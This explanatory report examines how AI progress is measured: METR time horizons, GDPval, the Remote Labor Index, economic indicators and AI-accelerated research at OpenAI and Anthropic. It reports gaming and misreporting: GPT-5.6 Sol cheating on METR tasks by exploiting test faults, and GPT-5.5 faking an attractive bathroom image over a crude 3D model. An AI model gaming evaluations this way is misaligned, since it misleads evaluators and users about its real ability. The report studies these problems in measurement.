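METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon describe how long a task takes a human, and that AI agents usually finish several times faster. People often misread the hours as how long an AI can work alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, the model always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again after a failure would therefore often have been useless.

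### From minutes to hours

In January 2026 METR expanded the collection to 228 tasks and tested or re-tested 14 models. In the table, the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
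| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours or more | Outside the reliable range |

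In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves. The mistake made the curves flatter, so for strong models they crossed the 50% line at too long a task length. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the January figures don't, so those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little too high.

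When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The series also has gaps, because METR lacks the staff to test every model. In the summer of 2026, METR had no time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The three doubling times in use all come from METR's data, but they are calculated from different selections of models and tasks. The choice between them changes the projected date when the horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose this milestone partly because new employees start to become productive after about a month, so an AI with such a horizon might be able to learn the background knowledge a job requires.

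Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon has to double log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 times.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | Models since 2019: 207 days in the original study, 196 days in the January 2026 update | Spring 2028 |
| About 4 months | Models since 2023, on the 228 tasks: 131 days | May 2027 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, on the 228 tasks | January 2027 |

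(Using 131 days instead of four months moves the middle date to June 2027.)

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029. Models have since exceeded the long-term trend, so extrapolating from a 12-hour horizon moves that date about a year earlier, even with the old doubling time of seven months.

The 89-day figure is the most fragile because it uses the fewest models and depends heavily on the choice of tasks. With the original 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Another reason for caution is Fithian's (2026) finding, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with little extra ability, but going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon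 of about five minutes, so part of the growth since then may come from models moving through this range. But that can't explain the later rise from five hours to 12.

The growth rate is nevertheless more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task is half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves but the growth rate stays the same.

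The projected date, though, depends as much on the starting point as on the growth rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working month (167 hours) between July 2026 and October 2027, using the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 instead of the central estimate of 12 hours. Requiring a higher success rate has a larger effect. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is about 7.2 doublings short of 167 hours. At the same pace, AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks in June 2028, 13 months after reaching 50%.

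### Too few long tasks

METR could not have confirmed any of these dates with the 228 tasks, because none takes longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. METR's March analysis found that four out of five such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading horizons by about 30%, but the analysis could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

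With so little data on the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. If it had succeeded at everything under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine, because the curve would be steeper and would reach 50% at a shorter task length. Its 80% horizon would have almost doubled, to over two hours. Because the 50% horizon can fall when performance improves, it is a poor basis for a precise trigger.

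A few tasks can change a model's horizon just as much. About 15% of the 228 tasks are public, and removing them lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes but barely changes those of most other models. Nearly all of the drop comes from a small set of machine-learning problems called RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may just be unusually good at problems of this type.

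As with ARC-AGI, a developer could also train on tasks that resemble the private ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's main source of longer tasks publishes a description of each one. The original collection had only about six tasks of two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, so training on similar contests could have raised a model's horizon. The post doesn't show that any developer did this, and the larger collection makes this harder to do.

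### The cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the rule for scoring cheating made more difference than all these statistical choices. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended.

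| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed the working-month milestone. Under the usual rule, it was almost four doublings away.

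The usual rule makes sense for someone who wants work done, since a trick that earns a passing score doesn't produce a working program. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Ignoring the cheating attempts is no better, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly because of the long-term trend. This was a reasonable judgment, but a measurement interpreted using the trend can't also serve as an independent check on it.

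### Access on the developers' terms

METR can test public models without a developer's permission, but some of its most useful evidence comes from inside the companies. For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions. It also let METR see the model's unedited reasoning, which presumably makes cheating easier to detect. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published text.

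METR says it understood this review to cover only confidential information and did not change any conclusions as a result. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Anthropic used a similar right more visibly after METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research in the autumn of 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help other developers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the investigation covered models that Anthropic had not released, so other researchers could not repeat the tests.

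A developer can also refuse future access, so any evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with it. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding. But as developers keep their best models in-house for longer, a series limited to public models will lag further behind the most capable ones.

### Software tasks and real work

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that software development is not general intelligence. Reliability matters a great deal to a company that wants to leave an AI unsupervised, but less where people can easily check the result or where an attacker needs to succeed only once. Kwa and colleagues also found that the 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, so demanding more reliability delays a milestone without changing the trend.

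His point about software is harder to answer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) applied the same method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the recent acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models on them.

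Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the tasks as contrived and says the group of people METR timed was small and biased. Most of the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, involve no coordination with others, and seldom penalise mistakes. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messier. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. This is stronger evidence for the trend than for any particular time horizon in hours.

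Developers' own data suggest a much larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also extrapolates METR-style horizons from an index of benchmark scores and finds them 33 and 41 times too long, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because METR's testers come to a task without background knowledge, whereas a company's engineers know their own code. In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. If that ratio also held at OpenAI, Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. Even that gap would make a 12-hour horizon a bad guide to how much of an engineer's day an AI can take over.

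METR has since tried to address both the shortage of long tasks and their tidiness. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new collection includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

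In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to real research but harder to score, because usefulness depends on the judgment of METR's own staff.

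## Paid work as a measure: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and economic statistics

Two tests from the autumn of 2025 also rely on human judges, who compare an AI's version of paid work with a professional's. In the first results from GDPval, built by OpenAI, the best system matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. In the first results from the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, the best system did so on only 2.5%.

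### How the two tests work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* around the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote from a price list. The main results come from 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public. Other professionals in the same occupation rank the deliverables without being told who or what produced them. Each comparison takes over an hour. The top score, 47.6%, went to Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

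*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished projects, collected mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. For one project, the freelancer used photographs to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features. The automation rate is the share of projects on which judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

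| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Written by professionals for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
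| Tasks kept private | 1,100 of 1,320 | 230 of 240 |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

### Why the results differ

GDPval's more precise instructions probably explain only part of the 19-fold gap between it and the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* suggests that AI may do well on GDPval because its task descriptions are detailed, while freelance briefs leave more out. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison for Epoch AI, that both tests supply all the necessary information and nothing irrelevant.

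Project length is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. The median project takes 11.5 hours, compared with four hours for GDPval, and the averages exaggerate the difference because a few projects are very long. On GDPval, models do best on tasks of under two hours and get worse as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall with length. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finish some coding that would take a person hours. METR's time-horizon method assumes that longer tasks are harder, so it doesn't work for these projects.

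File types seem to matter most. GDPval tasks mainly require text and office files, which language models handle well. In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the most common fault in failed projects was poor quality (45.6%), including childlike images and 3D models. Other faults were incomplete work (35.7%), such as truncated videos, and technical problems (17.6%), such as corrupt files. The successes included report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval tasks.

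The Remote Labor Index also excludes some work that AI does well. Judges had to inspect the results in a web viewer, so Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The 2.5% figure therefore probably understated how much of all remote work AI could do in 2025.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have fairly close standards of acceptance, since both require work as good as a professional's. GDPval is strict in that usable work can still lose. A second group of experts judged about half of GPT-5's losing deliverables to be usable. The more important difference is that the Remote Labor Index requires a whole project, so an AI that produces four good animations but omits the fifth fails.

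### Later scores

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Brand and Burnham considered GDPval the closest to saturation of the tests they compared. OpenAI builds the test, sells some of the models tested and has published the tasks behind the headline scores, so it would be fairly easy to train for. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that mostly told it to check its formatting.

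Artificial Analysis (2026) runs the public GDPval tasks itself. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Astra is more efficient, but the company's method can't measure how often Astra matches a professional, because an AI judge compares the models only with one another.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply in mid-2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports an initial figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model. Counting the untested projects as failures would lower that figure to 14.6%.

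The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is too large to be luck. On 240 projects, those rates correspond to six and 38 successes, with rough 95% intervals of 1% to 5% and 12% to 21%.

Some of the gain may come from a better harness. The first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software. The systems tested in 2026 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it improved. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $150 for Fable 5. But Brand and Burnham learned that Claude Opus 4.5 had already had more time and software and scored only 3.75%, so those two changes alone did not produce the jump.

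The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge calibrated on earlier models. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the human judges' figure, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. AI grading could therefore overstate progress most for the newest models.

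### From test scores to time saved

A score of 47.6% doesn't mean that AI can take over almost half of the work. Someone has to check the result, and Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple formula. If the AI takes M minutes, an expert takes R minutes to review its work, and the expert then does the task alone in H minutes whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

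M + R + (1 − w) × H

where w is the AI's win rate. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, H was 404 and w was 39%, which gives 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert at producing a deliverable, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. If w rose to 74% and nothing else changed, the expert would still work less than twice as fast.

The formula assumes that the expert starts again instead of repairing the AI's draft, which can understate the benefit of using AI. It also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, so it can overstate that benefit. Experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis.

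Real jobs also involve finding out what needs doing, which neither test measures. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is one small organisation's judgment, but it fits Brand and Burnham's view that high scores on such tests would change how people work without automating whole jobs.

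### Signals from the economy

If AI can do paid work, the effects should eventually appear in economic statistics. The table compares four possible signals.

| Signal | Who measures it | How late it arrives | What else could move it | Could a developer inflate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | The developers | Weeks or months after customers buy | Prices, marketing, wider use of existing abilities | Yes |
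| Firms' adoption of AI | US Census Bureau, in a survey every two weeks | Soon after firms start using AI | Question wording, fashion | To some extent |
| Employment of young workers in exposed jobs | Economists using payroll records | Months or years after AI can do the work | Interest rates, earlier over-hiring | Hardly |
| Productivity | US Bureau of Labor Statistics, every quarter | Probably years | Recessions, other investment | Hardly |

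Revenue is the first economic measure to appear, and it shows that customers will pay, which a benchmark cannot show. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes revenue growth at the leading developers in 2025 as historically fast. Some forecasters use revenue as an input to their forecasts. But a developer can sell below cost with investors' money, or announce an annual rate based on its best month. Revenue can also grow for years because more people buy the same capability, so it is a poor measure of generality.

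Adoption has a similar weakness. A firm that uses a chatbot for one newsletter may count the same as a firm that has automated its accounts department. More firms will also say yes when asked about any use of AI than when asked about using it to produce goods or services. A developer could raise measured adoption by having its model built into office software that its customers already own. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached almost 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, but much of this use may be occasional.

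AI may affect young workers early because firms can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Economists at Stanford, using records from the payroll company ADP, reported in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. An AI developer could hardly fake such a decline, but its cause is hard to establish because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

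Employers' explanations are not a reliable measure of how many jobs are lost to AI. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. The count misses cuts that companies made because of AI without saying so, and it may include cuts that companies attributed to AI to avoid admitting that sales had fallen.

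Productivity, or output per hour worked, is the closest of the four to what people mean by economic transformation. It is also the slowest, and it misses benefits that users don't pay for. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid, much of which would never appear in productivity figures.

Developers can also influence economic evidence by helping to produce it. In November 2026, *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, reported shifting demand for freelance work and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Upwork's records are valuable, and the finding may well be right, but both companies benefit from the message that AI creates better-paid projects. The finding would be more convincing if independent economists could analyse the same records.

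### Costly to fake, but late

Patwardhan and colleagues say they built GDPval partly because adoption and growth figures lag. Test scores can change before companies reorganise their work, but they are much easier to influence than employment or productivity across a whole economy.

Because productivity growth responds late to AI, the lack of a clear rise is only weak evidence against take-off. Suppose, hypothetically, that a planner thinks productivity growth has a 10% chance of rising clearly within two years if AI takes off, and a 2% chance if progress slows. If it rises, the odds of take-off against slow progress become five times higher. If it doesn't, they fall by only 8%, because she didn't expect a clear rise so soon in either case. The fakeable research milestone described earlier had the opposite problem, since its appearance shifted the odds only a little but its absence shifted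 them a lot.

A more serious objection is that capability may grow inside companies before it has any visible economic effect. If a developer kept its best system for its own research, the system would have no customers, appear in no adoption survey and replace few workers elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues think developers are best placed to track how far AI automates their research, and expect outside estimates based on indirect signals to be far less reliable.

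Financial markets might give an earlier warning than productivity statistics. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, includes them among four kinds of indicator of approaching AGI because investment, share prices and perhaps interest rates respond to expectations. However, developers can influence markets more easily than productivity statistics, since investors learn about unreleased systems largely from the companies that built them. Korinek acknowledges that markets are also prone to booms.

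Whether economic signals come too late also depends on how suddenly AI improves. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found broad, gradual improvement and little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. If that continues, and developers keep releasing their best models, workers and employers should notice many changes as they happen. The second condition is less secure, because a developer can choose to keep its best model to itself.

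## AI that does AI research: the laboratories' own measures

A developer that keeps its best model to itself will probably use it for AI research first. For Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up this research. They recommend that governments reassess their plans if AI automates more than half of it. Faster research would bring forward every milestone that depends on it. Suppose a system is ten years away at today's pace. If AI doubles the pace after two years, the remaining eight years of work take four, and the system arrives after six years. If AI instead multiplies the pace by eight, the system arrives after three years. The METR pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

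Outsiders can't directly observe how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks measure what models can do but not this effect. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the developers, and each measures something different.

### What researchers would watch for

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading developers, four had left them, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewers invited 182 people and found many of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the study can't show how common each view is. Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI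 risks. Participants at leading developers mostly saw a clear path to such automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Field and colleagues also asked what would change participants' minds. Coding ability was the most common answer, given in eight interviews, and several people mentioned METR's time horizon. One professor would be impressed by 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. In five interviews, participants wanted a demonstration, such as an AI that trains a small language model almost unaided. Others would watch for a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, for developers keeping their most advanced systems for internal use, or for an AI that invents a new training method and shows that it works on a large model.

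By late 2026 the last two had happened in a loose sense. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But according to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them in informal polls and because individual gains are not the same as gains for the whole company. Internal use is also an ambiguous signal, because keeping a model in-house for a while is not new. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4.

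Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. METR's finding in November 2026 that models are weaker at judgment than at coding supports this view. One participant would therefore watch for a benchmark on which models learn to evaluate research ideas in fields they were not trained on. That milestone would be more relevant than lines of code, but someone would have to test the ideas before scoring the answers.

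### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman set a deadline of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

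Most of the evidence concerns how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than the humans worked. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company notes that its computing power had grown too.

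The agents' success rate on tasks that researchers gave them is more relevant than usage figures, which don't measure how well the agents did the work. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones.

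This is consistent with the claim, because an intern works "under human direction" by definition. But it shows that the definition is easy to meet, since OpenAI did not require a particular success rate or limit the amount of help. A task of four to eight hours takes at most one working day, while the definition mentions tasks of a few days. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

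OpenAI set the target, built the system and measured the result, and it had a public deadline to meet. But the announcement was not simply promotional, since it included the unflattering figure on interventions. Kahn (2026) also reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post the same time warning of growing dangers and calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

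### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Eleven days later Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as a prototype that uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At level 0 AI plays no part. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 5 it works without human involvement.

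Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

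Using one model to check another helps little if both make the same mistakes. Claude might, for example, overrate work that looks complete but needed a human to fix it. This worry is realistic because the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human judges did. Outsiders could test for the problem cheaply by having people rate a random sample of the tasks.

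Even with perfect ratings, the index is easy to misread because it counts only the tasks that pass a threshold. Suppose that AI's ability across tasks follows a bell curve and that it improves equally on all of them. Raising the share above the threshold from 1% to 26% then requires an improvement of about 1.7 standard deviations, while going from 26% to 50% requires only another 0.6. The share could therefore reach half quite soon even if Claude improved more slowly than it did in the spring and summer.

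### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's second measure is the pace of progress. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which the company interprets as a sustained doubling of that pace. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had focused on whether a model could replace its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by then. Anthropic also surveyed its staff, but METR (2026) considered the survey poor evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR added that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it, which is a good reason to measure acceleration separately.

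Anthropic soon came close to the threshold in the acceleration test. In a public report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

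METR then made its own estimate during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

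The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved fastest on such tasks.

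Whether the speedup has reached the threshold of two depends partly on whether all of it counts or only the part due to AI. The estimate of 1.9 is already slightly below two, and if AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). With a total of 2.8, the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which is above the threshold. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the threshold has already been crossed.

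A threshold of exactly two is a poor trigger when the best available estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. "Not met" could mean that the acceleration is probably below two, or that nobody has proved it is above two, and these call for different levels of caution. Anthropic would have done better to state in advance how probable a doubling must be before it acts.

### Why a 12-fold gain can become a twofold one

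OpenAI's agents run three times as long as its researchers work, Anthropic's staff feel 12 times as productive, and Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast. All three can be true, because speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. If AI makes a share a of the work k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate how much extra processors speed up a program. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic encountered this effect when Claude wrote more code and human review became the constraint.

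| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

If AI speeds up half of the work, making that half 12 times as fast instead of six times reduces the total time only slightly. Extending the speedup to three-quarters of the work saves much more time. Measures of how much of the work AI speeds up are therefore more informative than measures of how intensively laboratories use agents.

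According to Anthropic's internal figures, its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input (Business Today, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*), and the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% in about half a year. In some teams, reading everything these sessions produce could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

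The formula is too pessimistic in one respect because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less effort to write, a researcher may test ten versions of an idea instead of one. But those tests need computing power, which OpenAI expects to become a more important limit as others disappear.

The formula also leaves out feedback, in which a better model speeds up work on its successor. Suppose that the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop and that each generation lets the developer work 1.5 times as fast as before. If every generation requires the same amount of work, the second takes eight months and the third just over five, and any number of generations can be finished within three years. If each requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, they all take 12 months. If each requires twice as much, the second takes 16 months and the third about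 21. Progress therefore speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the work required, and it can slow down even as AI helps researchers more each year.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

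### Models that outsiders have not seen

A developer can also understate its progress. METR's estimate covered three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. These models are the main reason METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, without a lasting change of pace.

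This blind spot grows as progress speeds up. If a developer improves its models twice as fast as it used to and releases them after a six-month delay, outsiders are behind by what used to be a year's progress.

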